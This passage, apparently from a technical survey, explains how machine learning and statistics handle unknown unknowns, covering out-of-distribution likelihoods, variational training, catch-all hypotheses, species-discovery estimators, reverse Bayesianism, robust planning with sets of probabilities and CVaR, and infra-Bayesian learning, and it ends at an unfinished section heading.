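For 100 tosses of the biased coin, the divergence is zero and the entropy is 97 bits, so the average log-likelihood is −97. A source that always produces heads has a divergence of 74 bits but an entropy of zero, so its average is −74. Its likelihood is higher because it is more predictable. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so they may get higher likelihoods for the same reason.

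Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect in a restricted version of Glow to the variance of the pixels and the curvature of the model's density. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) also ask why the models never generate the unfamiliar images. Their answer is that a density can be very high in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. They propose identifying such regions by measuring the local number of dimensions.

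*Resultant* (2024) points out that image complexity can't explain failures where both sets of images are equally complex, and it considers the underlying causes unresolved. Another approach compares an input's likelihood under the trained model with its likelihood under a second model, which represents everything outside the training data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that this outside distribution is hard to obtain, so researchers choose a substitute. Their choice limits which unknown unknowns the comparison can reveal.

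### Variational training of large networks

The difficulty Ovadia and colleagues had with ImageNet was typical, and many researchers doubted that variational inference could work for large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) challenged this view with an optimiser called IVON. It takes about as much computation as Adam, a standard optimiser, but learns a mean and a variance for every weight.

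At each step, IVON draws random weights and calculates the gradient at those weights. It uses this gradient to estimate the curvature of the training error, or how quickly the error grows as a weight moves away from its mean. IVON gives a weight a small variance when the curvature is high, because the data then determine that weight closely. It still treats the weights as independent, so its variances can be too small when the weights are correlated, for the same reason as in the 0.19 example.

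On ImageNet, a network trained with IVON had an accuracy of 77.5 percent and a calibration error of 0.022, compared with 75.2 percent and 0.066 for the same network trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. With only the mean weights from IVON, the calibration error was 0.035, so averaging predictions over 64 random draws of the weights accounted for less than a third of the gain in calibration. IVON also slightly improved next-word prediction in a language model with 773 million parameters trained from scratch.

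Shen and colleagues tested calibration under shift on distorted CIFAR-10 images. IVON gave the best results when the distortion was mild but did clearly worse than SWAG when it was severe. SWAG is an older method that fits a bell curve to the weights a network passes through late in training. The test used a small network, so it doesn't show how IVON-trained language models behave under shift.

Researchers have since applied variational methods to fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model of about three billion parameters with IVON raised accuracy by 1.3 percent and reduced calibration error by 5.4 percent compared with AdamW. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) applies another variational method to models with up to 30 billion parameters and reports strong calibration under distribution shift.

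Averaging over 64 draws takes 64 passes through the network for every prediction, so the main computational burden has moved from training to use. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) replaces the draws with formulas that carry a mean and a variance through each layer in a single pass. That pass takes two to three times as long as an ordinary prediction.

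On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method could answer for 56.9 percent of the images while keeping errors to 1 percent of its answers, compared with 52.8 percent when using only the mean weights. But on ImageNet, temperature scaling of the mean network gave about the same calibration error, 1.3 percent against 1.4. These were ordinary test images, on which temperature scaling had also done well in 2019.

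Other researchers question how informative the learned variances are. Shen and colleagues report that IVON's predictions become suitably uncertain in gaps between data points, but *VIKING* (2025) found IVON's samples uninformative about uncertainty in a simple curve-fitting test. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested small models on 170 tables of data and found that averaging 16 draws gave no significant improvement over using the mean weights.

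Two newer papers report better results under distribution shift. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) builds on the tendency of ordinary training to favour some solutions over others, and reports better uncertainty estimates than ensembles on the most heavily distorted images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior depend on the new inputs and trains on simulated shifts. Both results come from the methods' own developers, and a method trained on simulated shifts may do less well on kinds of shift missing from its training.

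*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging makes systems more reliable under shift. Some researchers blame the overconfidence of variational networks on the approximation. That may not be the whole explanation, since Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that a more accurate posterior doesn't necessarily make a network more robust. The mayfly example makes this less surprising, because the biologist calculated her posterior exactly and was still certain of a wrong value.

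## How much belief should be kept for possibilities nobody has listed?

The biologist who allowed only for mayfly shares of 20 and 50 percent could have reserved a little probability for "neither". She would have had to do so in advance, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. It is hard to say how much to reserve and how evidence should change that amount.

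### None of the above

The reserve goes to what philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, which is that every hypothesis on the list is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a new disease, which belonged to the catch-all for a patient's symptoms until it was discovered. In *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), a reprint of a debate with the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1962, Barnard argued that probabilities add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

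Adding a catch-all to the scrap-of-leaf example shows why this is awkward. The products of prior and likelihood were 0.0007 for *Calineuria* and 0.000003 for *Doroneuria*. Suppose the biologist reserves 1 percent for "something else" and scales the two species down to make room. To update, she needs the probability of this picture if the object is something else. If she says 0.5, the posterior for "something else" is 88 percent. If she says 0.0001, it is 0.14 percent. The correct figure is an average over everything else the object might be, weighted by how probable each thing is, and she can't calculate it without the list she lacks. (NET-VISA's weight of 0.001 on new locations avoids the problem, because the model can calculate what an earthquake anywhere would look like.)

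The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 giving the catch-all no numerical prior. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) builds on this suggestion and leaves the catch-all's likelihood open too. The biologist can still compare the listed hypotheses, because the unknown numbers cancel. *Calineuria* is 233 times as probable as *Doroneuria* whatever she assumes about the catch-all. But her probabilities are now conditional on the truth being on the list.

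An unspecified reserve also avoids an objection by the philosopher John Earman. If every new theory draws its prior from a fixed reserve, later theories get smaller and smaller priors. If the reserve is 10 percent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth starts at about 0.01 percent. A reserve without a number can't run out like this, but it gives little help with decisions. A doctor considering a risky treatment wants to know how probable the disease is, and "very probable, if it is one of these forty" doesn't settle that. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, and I see no way for them to avoid it.

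In *Fishing for the Unknown Unknowns*, Niven claims that Bayes' rule can supply the missing number. His formula multiplies the prior probability of the unknown influences by the probability of the data given all influences, then divides by the probability of the data given only the known ones. The numerator therefore includes the catch-all's likelihood, which Niven suggests estimating from recent data. He suggests estimating the denominator from a controlled experiment or comparable historical data. But the formula is valid only if the denominator averages over cases with and without the unknown influence, and a controlled experiment would normally exclude that influence. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 percent of controlled tests and 5 percent of recent runs, and the prior is 0.3. The formula then gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. The comparison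 does show that something has changed.

### Counting what has turned up once

Statisticians can do better when the unlisted possibilities are kinds of thing that turn up in a sample, such as species. During the Second World War, Alan Turing noticed that the number of kinds seen exactly once carries information about the kinds not yet seen. His assistant I. J. Good later published the method:

chance that the next specimen is new ≈ number of species seen once / number of specimens

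If 30 of 1,000 specimens belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species is about 3 percent. This is because each of those 30, and none of the others, would have been new to someone who had seen only the remaining 999 specimens. Researchers have used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew.

A Bayesian alternative, the Dirichlet process, has a parameter alpha that sets how readily new kinds appear. After n specimens, the probabilities for the next one are

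a new species: alpha / (n + alpha)

a species already seen k times: k / (n + alpha)

With alpha = 10 and n = 1,000, the chance of a new species is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. This differs from the 3 percent above because nobody fitted alpha to the sample. A process with an alpha of 10 produces, on average, about ten species seen once in 1,000 specimens, for which Good and Turing's formula would also give 1 percent. An alpha of about 31 would produce 30 such species on average, and the chance of a new one would then be 3 percent. The chance falls as the sample grows, but never to zero. With alpha = 10, the next 9,000 specimens would add about 23 species.

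### Probabilities for things without names

It may seem odd to assign a probability to something nobody has thought of. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes such an event from one that people considered and judged impossible. For example, a traveller who stumbles on a giant panda may never have asked herself how probable pandas were.

Zabell starts with a rule from 1838, in which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one category, "new species not yet observed", to those already known. If t species were known at the start, the new category has probability 1/(N + t + 1) after N observations. With 54 taxa and 1,000 specimens, that is about 0.09 percent. De Morgan's justification was unclear, but Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball and one coloured ball for each known species. Each drawn ball goes back with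 an extra ball, which has the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. If the urn starts with only a black ball of weight alpha, the result is the Dirichlet process formula.

Zabell explains why this rule deserves attention by assigning probabilities to patterns of repetition instead of to named species. Before collecting three specimens, a biologist can't say how probable a panda is, but she can say how probable it is that the first and third will be the same species. With alpha = 1, all three match with probability 1/3, all three differ with probability 1/6, and each of the three ways for exactly two to match has probability 1/6.

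Those last three are equal because the order of the specimens makes no difference, an assumption called exchangeability. The mathematician John Kingman proved in 1978 that any exchangeable pattern behaves as if each recurring species had a fixed but unknown frequency, possibly alongside other species that each appear only once. The Dirichlet process adds further assumptions, so exchangeability alone isn't enough to derive its formula.

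Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a survey. If the biologist moves her net to another river, she can no longer use the 1,000 specimens from the old one to estimate how often she will find a new species. The Finnish specimens from 2022 came partly from different lakes than those from 2021, so a forecast based on the 2021 specimens would have needed the same caution. The formulas also work only if somebody recognises a new species on sight. The Oregon classifier put every image into one of 54 taxa, so a count based on its output would never have included anything outside those 54.

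Even a good estimate of 3 percent doesn't indicate what the new species will be. It could be an unremarkable midge or an invasive mussel that blocks water pipes. Assessing the risk requires considering harm as well as frequency, because a rare discovery may matter more than all the common ones together.

### Making room for a discovery

When someone discovers a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones have to shrink to make room for it. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derive a rule for this from assumptions about how a person's choices before and after a discovery should fit together. One assumption is that her ranking of lotteries shouldn't depend on which actions she is considering. The rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Someone who gave two species probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and now gives a third 0.1, should lower the first two to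 0.54 and 0.36. This is the reverse of ordinary updating, which removes possibilities and keeps the ratios among the rest. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

The Dirichlet process follows the rule too. If one species has turned up 600 times and a second species 200 times, the first is three times as probable as the second, both before and after a new species appears.

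Later work relaxes the original theory. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2016) consider people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and represent how likely these people think such discoveries are and how good or bad they expect the consequences to be. The theory can then include the missing harm, but a person's choices reveal only what she expects, which may be badly wrong.

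An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn shows where the ratio rule works and where it causes problems. A food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for *Salmonella*. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20 percent chance if it is unclean. Before testing, she considers the two hypotheses equally probable. All five tests are positive, which would be very unlikely even in an unclean kitchen. It then occurs to her that the test strips may have been contaminated, which would make every test positive. The table gives all three hypotheses equal priors once contamination is included.

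| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Posterior before the discovery | Posterior after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen, sound strips | 0.0000000001 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| Unclean kitchen, sound strips | 0.00032 | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | not listed | 99.97% |

The second hypothesis is 3.2 million times as probable as the first both before and after the inspector adds a new hypothesis, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Wenmackers and Romeijn use the same principle, which lets a hypothesis she thought of only later gain support from evidence she already had.

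But she came to find out whether the kitchen is clean. If the strips are contaminated, the test results are no evidence either way, and she is back to even odds. When she adds up the cases, the probability that the kitchen is unclean is now almost exactly 50 percent. Before the discovery, she thought "unclean" was 3.2 million times as probable as "clean". If she kept that ratio, she might close a restaurant because of a faulty test.

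Steele and Stefánsson are among the critics of the ratio rule, and in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* they ask whether conservative belief change can be extended to new possibilities at all. A defender of the rule could reply that the inspector's old hypotheses were "clean kitchen and sound strips" and "unclean kitchen and sound strips", whose ratio does survive in the table. But she had never thought about the strips, so nothing in her old beliefs favoured this description over plain "clean" and "unclean", and the two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions about the restaurant.

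In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson treat the problem as part of the larger question of how far rationality, understood as internal consistency, extends to people with limited awareness. The inspector's new probabilities must be consistent with one another, but consistency alone doesn't determine which old ratio she should keep. To decide, she has to consider how contaminated strips would have produced her evidence. The ratio rule is a sensible default when a discovery doesn't affect how the old possibilities compare, as when one more species turns up in a net.

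### Putting a number on unmodelled error

Reactor builders sometimes claim one failure per million years of operation. At that rate, the chance of even one failure in the roughly 15,000 reactor-years so far would be about 1.5 percent, yet failures have happened. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) mentions this case and tests two ways of making stated uncertainties more realistic, both based on how far independent measurements of the same quantity disagree.

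Suppose two measurements give 1 and −1, each with a standard error of 0.5. The usual calculation combines them into an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.35, which is more precise than either measurement, although the two clearly conflict. A method that William Press published in 1996 treats each measurement as either right or wrong. If, for illustration, each is right half the time and a wrong one could fall anywhere from −10 to 10, the probability is only about 6 percent that both are right, 62 percent that exactly one is, and 31 percent that neither is. The posterior is a weighted mixture of these cases, so it is much wider. In practice, the method also estimates how often measurements are right.

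The second method, by Bernal and Peacock (2018), assumes that every measurement has some value but may be off by an unknown amount and have the wrong error bar. Hatfield applied both methods to three problems. The table gives the ranges that contain the middle 90 percent of the posterior.

| Quantity | Usual method | Press | Bernal and Peacock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halo-mass parameter in a model of galaxies and dark matter (powers of ten, in solar masses) | 11.8 to 12.6 | 11.2 to 13.8 | 10.9 to 13.8 |
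| Rate at which colliding photons produce matter, relative to theory | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.23 to 4.8 | 0.44 to 2.5 |
| Laser energy needed for fusion ignition (megajoules) | 9 to 12 | 7 to 33 | 4 to 73 |

In the most telling result, for the photon, the usual range excludes 1. This suggests that the accepted theory is wrong, but the three data sources behind that range disagree with one another. Both wider ranges include 1, and Hatfield sees no reason yet to doubt the theory.

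Hatfield reports that the two methods normally double the central uncertainty, approximately, and raise the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. In the photon case, however, the central uncertainty grew ten to twenty times, so doubling isn't a safe rule of thumb. The two methods typically differ by a factor of about ten in the extremes.

Hatfield had only one estimate for the fusion problem, an illustrative 10 megajoules, and so used the field's record of failed predictions in place of disagreement between measurements. The prior gave no probability to values below 2 megajoules, the approximate energy of the National Ignition Facility in California, which had not yet achieved ignition. In December 2022 the facility achieved ignition with 2.05 megajoules. Although the calculation was designed to allow for surprises, it had ruled out ignition at a slightly lower energy.

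Hatfield also tested the methods on tampered data. Each of 100 trials had four measurements, one of which Hatfield had replaced with a random value. The usual method came close to the true value in 40 percent of trials, Bernal and Peacock's in 41 percent and Press's in 90 percent. The test suited Press's method because the false data were wrong in the way it assumes. Hatfield notes that an attacker who corrupted several sources could still defeat Press's method.

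Both methods depend on the measurements having separate faults. Comparing two telescopes may reveal faults in their instruments, but if astronomers interpret both using the same mistaken physics, the results can agree closely and still be wrong. The ensembles of neural networks that shared a mistake had the same weakness. Hatfield therefore recommends using sources of evidence that are as different as possible, and treats the resulting probabilities as rough orders of magnitude.

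## How can a system reason when outcomes have no known probabilities?

Hatfield's methods widen a probability distribution, but they still produce one. Sometimes a program can list every possible next outcome but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, at first without using probability.

### Choices for and against a program

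In *Nondeterministic algorithms*, Floyd (1967) described programs that make choices without specifying how. His "choose" operator, as *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* explains, returns a value that lets the program finish without breaking any of its conditions, if such a value exists. If a program chooses x from 1, 2 and 3 and then requires that x² = 4, the operator returns 2. In practice, the computer finds this value by backtracking, trying one value and going back to try another if it fails. Floyd wanted to spare programmers from writing that search each time.

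Computer scientists call such a choice angelic because it works in the program's favour, and they call a choice that works against the program demonic. In the same example, an opponent would set x to 1 or 3 and make the program fail. Programmers usually treat a program's input as demonic, since a correct program has to work for every input. Dijkstra's *Guarded Commands, Nondeterminacy and Formal Derivation of Programs* introduced program components whose starting state need not determine their final state, and a calculus for deriving programs from them.

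Neither kind of choice has a probability. Nothing in the example says how often x will be 2. (People also call a language model nondeterministic when it answers the same question differently each time, but that is run-to-run variation, a separate matter.)

### Plans that might work and plans that must

A planning program looks for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. In nondeterministic planning, each action has a list of possible outcomes, with no probabilities attached to them. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) gives the example of a café robot picking up an item. The robot needs an empty arm and a charged battery, and afterwards it either holds the item or has a flat battery.

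*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) defines three kinds of plan. To illustrate them, suppose the café robot can also get a new battery and has a second, slower grip that never fails.

| Plan | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | It reaches the goal if the outcomes happen to be the right ones | Try the ordinary grip, with no provision for a flat battery |
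| Strong | It reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are, in a limited number of steps | Try the ordinary grip. If the battery goes flat, get a new one and use the slow grip |
| Strong cyclic | It always has a way to reach the goal, but may repeat steps | Try the ordinary grip. If the battery goes flat, get a new one and try again, as often as necessary |

A weak plan treats the outcomes as angelic and a strong plan treats them as demonic. A strong cyclic plan assumes fairness. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) describes an action's possible outcomes as fair if none of them can be skipped forever. Suppose the ordinary grip works one time in ten, independently of earlier attempts. The chance of 50 failures in a row is then about 0.5 percent. If it works one time in a hundred, the robot needs roughly ten times as many attempts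 to be equally sure of success. The plan is the same in both cases, so the planner doesn't need the probability, although it affects how long the coffee is likely to take.

If the cup is glued to the table, the robot will change batteries forever. Fairness is an assumption about the world, and a planner can't check it from the list of outcomes.

Rodriguez and colleagues let users state which actions are fair, and under what conditions. Suppose a robot has to clear a pile of blocks without knowing how many there are. Each time it removes a block, the pile is either empty or not. The pile must run out if the robot keeps removing blocks and eventually stops adding any, but it may never run out if the robot adds a block for every one it removes. So removing a block is fair only if the robot eventually stops adding blocks. Their planner accepts such conditions and can treat other actions in the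 same problem as adversarial.

Angelic choice is also useful for finding cautious plans. *PRP Rebooted* (2023) describes a planner that turns each possible outcome into a separate deterministic action. An ordinary planner can then choose the outcomes that lead to the goal, which produces a weak plan. A strong cyclic plan must contain a weak plan for every state it might reach, so a program can build a strong cyclic plan by finding weak plans for the states not yet covered.

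A strong plan's guarantee is valuable, but often no strong plan exists. The planner also rejects a route with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, just as it rejects one that fails half the time. Most people know more than which outcomes are possible, even if they can't give exact probabilities.

### Sets of probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses "Knightian uncertainty" to mean roughly the same as unknown unknowns. Other researchers also use the term when the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities aren't, and sets of probability distributions address that narrower problem.

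The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. Lehman and colleagues report that he thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Daniel Ellsberg famously challenged this view in 1961. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 100 if the ball's colour matches the bet.

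| Bet | Winning colours | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 33 |
| B | Black | 0 to 67 |
| C | Red or yellow | 33 to 100 |
| D | Black or yellow | 67 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single probability for black fits both preferences. Someone who prefers A to B must think black is less probable than red. But D differs from C only in winning on black instead of red, so someone who prefers D to C must think black is more probable.

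A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can represent this person's beliefs. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, require the set to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black one from 0 to 2/3.

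In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that certain axioms about preferences lead to a rule for choosing with such a set. The rule is called maxmin expected utility:

value of an action = lowest expected utility of the action under any distribution in the set

A person following the rule picks the action with the higher value in each pair. They choose A (worth 33) over B (worth 0), and D (worth 67) over C (worth 33). The common preferences are therefore consistent with a definite rule, though this does not show that the rule is a good one.

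### A bet on rain

Suppose a system must choose between a sure 40 and a bet that pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, and it knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.7. The bet's expected value is then between 20 and 70. A system using maxmin would judge the bet by the lowest of these values, 20, and take the sure 40. A system that used the midpoint of the probability range, 0.45, would value the bet at 45 and accept it.

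The two people disagree because the break-even probability, 0.4, lies inside the range. Both would bet if the range were 0.5 to 0.7. The upper end of the range doesn't affect the maxmin choice here. Someone using maxmin would still take the 40 if the chance of rain were between 0.2 and 0.99.

A less strict rule allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Here it permits both choices. That may fairly describe what the evidence supports, but a machine still has to choose one.

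### Planning against an opponent

A robot or a delivery drone makes a series of choices, each of which affects the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a list of states, a list of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Each step also has a reward or a cost. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published robust versions, in which a set of distributions replaces each single one. An imaginary opponent picks the worst distribution from the set:

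V(state) = max over actions of min over distributions in the set of [reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

Here V is the worst-case value of a state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A program can start with any guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

This works only if the opponent's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. Suppose a drone flies a route with two legs, and the wind helps it on one leg and hinders it on the other, but nobody knows which. The drone completes a leg with probability 0.9 if the wind helps and 0.7 if it hinders, so it completes both with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 whichever way the wind blows. The equation treats the legs separately, so the opponent can make the wind hinder the drone on both, and the answer is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

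Researchers call the separate version rectangular. On a graph with one leg's probability on each axis, letting both vary freely from 0.7 to 0.9 fills a square, but the real wind allows only two points. The extra caution makes the calculation easier, because with a linked set the worst choice in one state depends on the opponent's choices elsewhere, and the program can't work out the states one at a time. Without rectangular sets, the problem is NP-hard in general, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015).

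### A budget for bad luck

A planner can instead limit how much the opponent may change the probabilities over a whole journey, so the opponent can't do its worst at every step. Chow and colleagues let the opponent multiply the probability of each step by some number, as long as the results are still valid probabilities and the product of the multipliers along any journey is at most η, the budget. With a budget of 10, the opponent could make one step ten times as probable, or one step twice as probable and another five times as probable.

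They prove that planning against this opponent is the same as minimising a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR at a level of 10 percent is the average cost of the worst 10 percent of outcomes. A budget of η corresponds to a level of 1/η.

A one-step example shows why. A delivery is on time with probability 0.9, 10 minutes late with probability 0.08, and 100 minutes late with probability 0.02. The average delay is 2.8 minutes, but for the worst 10 percent of deliveries it is (0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100) / 0.1 = 28 minutes. An opponent with a budget of 10 would first raise the probability of the 100-minute delay as far as possible, from 0.02 to 0.2. It would then raise the probability of the 10-minute delay from 0.08 to 0.8, which leaves no probability for on-time deliveries. The average delay would then be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 minutes, the same as the original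 average for the worst 10 percent.

| Budget | Share of worst outcomes averaged | Worst-case average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.8 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 5.6 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | 28 minutes |
| 50 | 2% | 100 minutes |

For longer journeys, Chow and colleagues give an algorithm that tracks how much of the budget is left. Suppose the budget is 10 and the drone suffers a setback whose probability the opponent had doubled. The remaining budget is 5, so from then on the drone plans for the worst 20 percent of outcomes instead of the worst 10 percent. Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on finding paths across a grid with thousands of positions.

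Dietterich illustrates the trade-off in this caution with a plan whose worst 10 percent of results had an average reward of 3.06. Optimising for those results raised their average to 3.94 but considerably reduced the reward in the better cases. He considers this worthwhile in fields such as conservation, where a plan with a good average can still let a species die out a quarter of the time. Adversarial training similarly trains a neural network against an opponent that can alter each input by a limited amount.

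The equivalence is exact, but it covers only errors in the probabilities of listed outcomes. If the model assigns zero probability to a 1,000-minute delay, multiplying that probability by ten still gives zero.

### Objections to the worst case

A person who follows maxmin one decision at a time can miss a larger certain gain. Suppose a second bet pays 100 if it stays dry, and its expected value is between 30 and 80. Maxmin prefers a sure 40 to this bet too. Taking the sure amount both times gives 80, but the two bets together would have paid 100 whatever the weather. Considering both decisions at once solves this, since the worst case for the pair of bets is then 100, but a system that makes thousands of small choices can't always consider them together.

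New information can also widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose a bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet is worth 50, so a bettor using maxmin prefers it to a sure 40. A friend who has seen both the coin and the weather then offers to say, truthfully and for free, whether they "match", meaning heads with rain or tails with dry weather. If they match, the probability of heads equals the chance of rain, which is between 0.2 and 0.7. If they don't, it equals the chance of dry weather, which is between 0.3 and 0.8. The bet's maxmin value is now 20 or 30, so the bettor takes the sure 40 after either answer. A bettor who foresaw this would pay up to 10 not to hear the report.

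One reply is to choose a complete plan in advance. Before the report, the plan "bet on heads whatever my friend says" is worth 50, which beats any plan that gives up the bet. The person must then keep to the plan after the report, even though the updated range favors giving up the bet. This reply is more convincing for machines than for people because a programmer can build in the commitment, but the machine then no longer chooses its action from its updated range, as it usually would.

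Someone also has to choose the set of probabilities. Suppose it rained on 450 of 1,000 similar days. A standard 95 percent interval for the chance of rain is about 0.42 to 0.48, so a system using maxmin accepts the original bet. A 99.9 percent interval starts just below 0.40, so the same system refuses the bet. More data would narrow the range, but here the decision depends on the confidence level. A planner can at least solve the problem for several budgets, as Dietterich suggests, and show how much expected reward is lost with each increase in safety. If one action is best across all reasonable sets, the exact choice of set doesn't matter.

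### Learning which set is right

It would be better if a system could learn the set from experience. This is one aim of infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. It extends Bayesian learning by using convex sets of distributions as hypotheses.

Most proofs about learning assume realizability, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. A machine inside the world normally can't have such a hypothesis, because an exact description would be far larger than the machine. Realizability can also fail when the world contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak describe a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may not belong to it, and if Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false.

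Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, require only that one hypothesis be correct in what it specifies, even if it leaves some probabilities open. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but a hypothesis can give only a set of possible distributions for the behavior of the people around it. In each round the robot picks an action, and the environment may respond with any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, including one that depends on everything the robot has done so far.

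They measure how well a learner does by its regret over T rounds:

regret = T × (best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis) − expected total reward

In the rain example, a person who knew only the true range would take the sure 40 every day, so the benchmark for 100 days is 4,000. A learner that earned 4,000 would have no regret, even if it rained on 70 days and betting daily would have earned 7,000. Appel and Kosoy chose this modest benchmark because an earlier result shows that regret measured against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The learner must do better if its hypotheses also include "the chance of rain is at least 0.6" and that is true. The benchmark for this hypothesis is 60 a day, and a learner with low regret on all its hypotheses must come close to it.

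Their learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market's current forecast and gains money if the hypothesis is true and the forecast falls outside that hypothesis's set. Another, pessimistic bettor gains money when the forecast reward is too high. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the total money stays constant. No bettor can therefore profit indefinitely, so neither kind of forecasting error can continue indefinitely.

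Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T for two types of problem. These are the robust linear bandit, a repeated choice among options whose possible results obey linear constraints, and the robust Markov decision process played in episodes. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies such a bound by ten, so the limit on the average shortfall per round falls to a tenth. For the Markov decision process, the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) but depended less strongly on the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the new bound becomes lower only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and using the same reward scale for both bounds.

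The proofs for decision processes did not include a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak provide one for a special case of the linear bandit, in which the possible actions and results each form a ball. Their learner keeps a region of average results that it considers possible, plays the action with the best worst case inside that region, and enlarges the region when results fall outside it. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of results with a simplex, the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list. Learning can be hard even when finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy. Kosoy and Pathak disclose in their October 2026 paper that language models drafted the appendix proofs from their notes, so independent checking would be welcome.

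### The Knightian blindspot

All these methods start from a list of possible results. Lehman and colleagues argue that this habit has given machine learning a blind spot. They mainly criticise reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its expected reward, usually in a Markov decision process. They say researchers assume both that the environment will be the same in use as in training and that nothing an agent does in one episode affects the next. The agent therefore learns the best solution to a fixed problem.

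They also argue that training harder on the anticipated risks can make the unanticipated ones worse, because the agent learns to rely on the designers' assumptions. Their example is the mortgage crisis of 2007, before which lenders had optimised their business around the assumption that many risky loans would not fail together.

Biological evolution is their counterexample. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there, although nothing had prepared them for those waters. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, and later events remove the ones that fail. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, usually collect and imagine as many problems as they can, train one system on them, and hope it generalises. Dietterich made a similar comparison in his address and recommended keeping several different methods available in case one fails.

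A defender of reinforcement learning could reply that the problem lies in narrow training environments rather than the formalism, since a Markov decision process can have any number of states, including ones the agent has never met. On this view, the remedy is more varied training. Lehman and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They accept that extensions such as meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt to new tasks, answer their criticism in theory, but argue that they don't in practice. The dispute is therefore largely an empirical one about how far broad training generalises.

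One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that people notice the mussels that survived the voyage but not the species that died in the tanks. A method that works by discarding failures has to let them happen first, and for self-driving cars these would be crashes. It is more practical to filter candidates before release by testing them on problems that arose only after their training. Such a test can include a kind of event that none of the designers had listed. Lehman and colleagues themselves stress the value of the order in which new problems appear.

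## What can adversarial learning do about unknown distributions?

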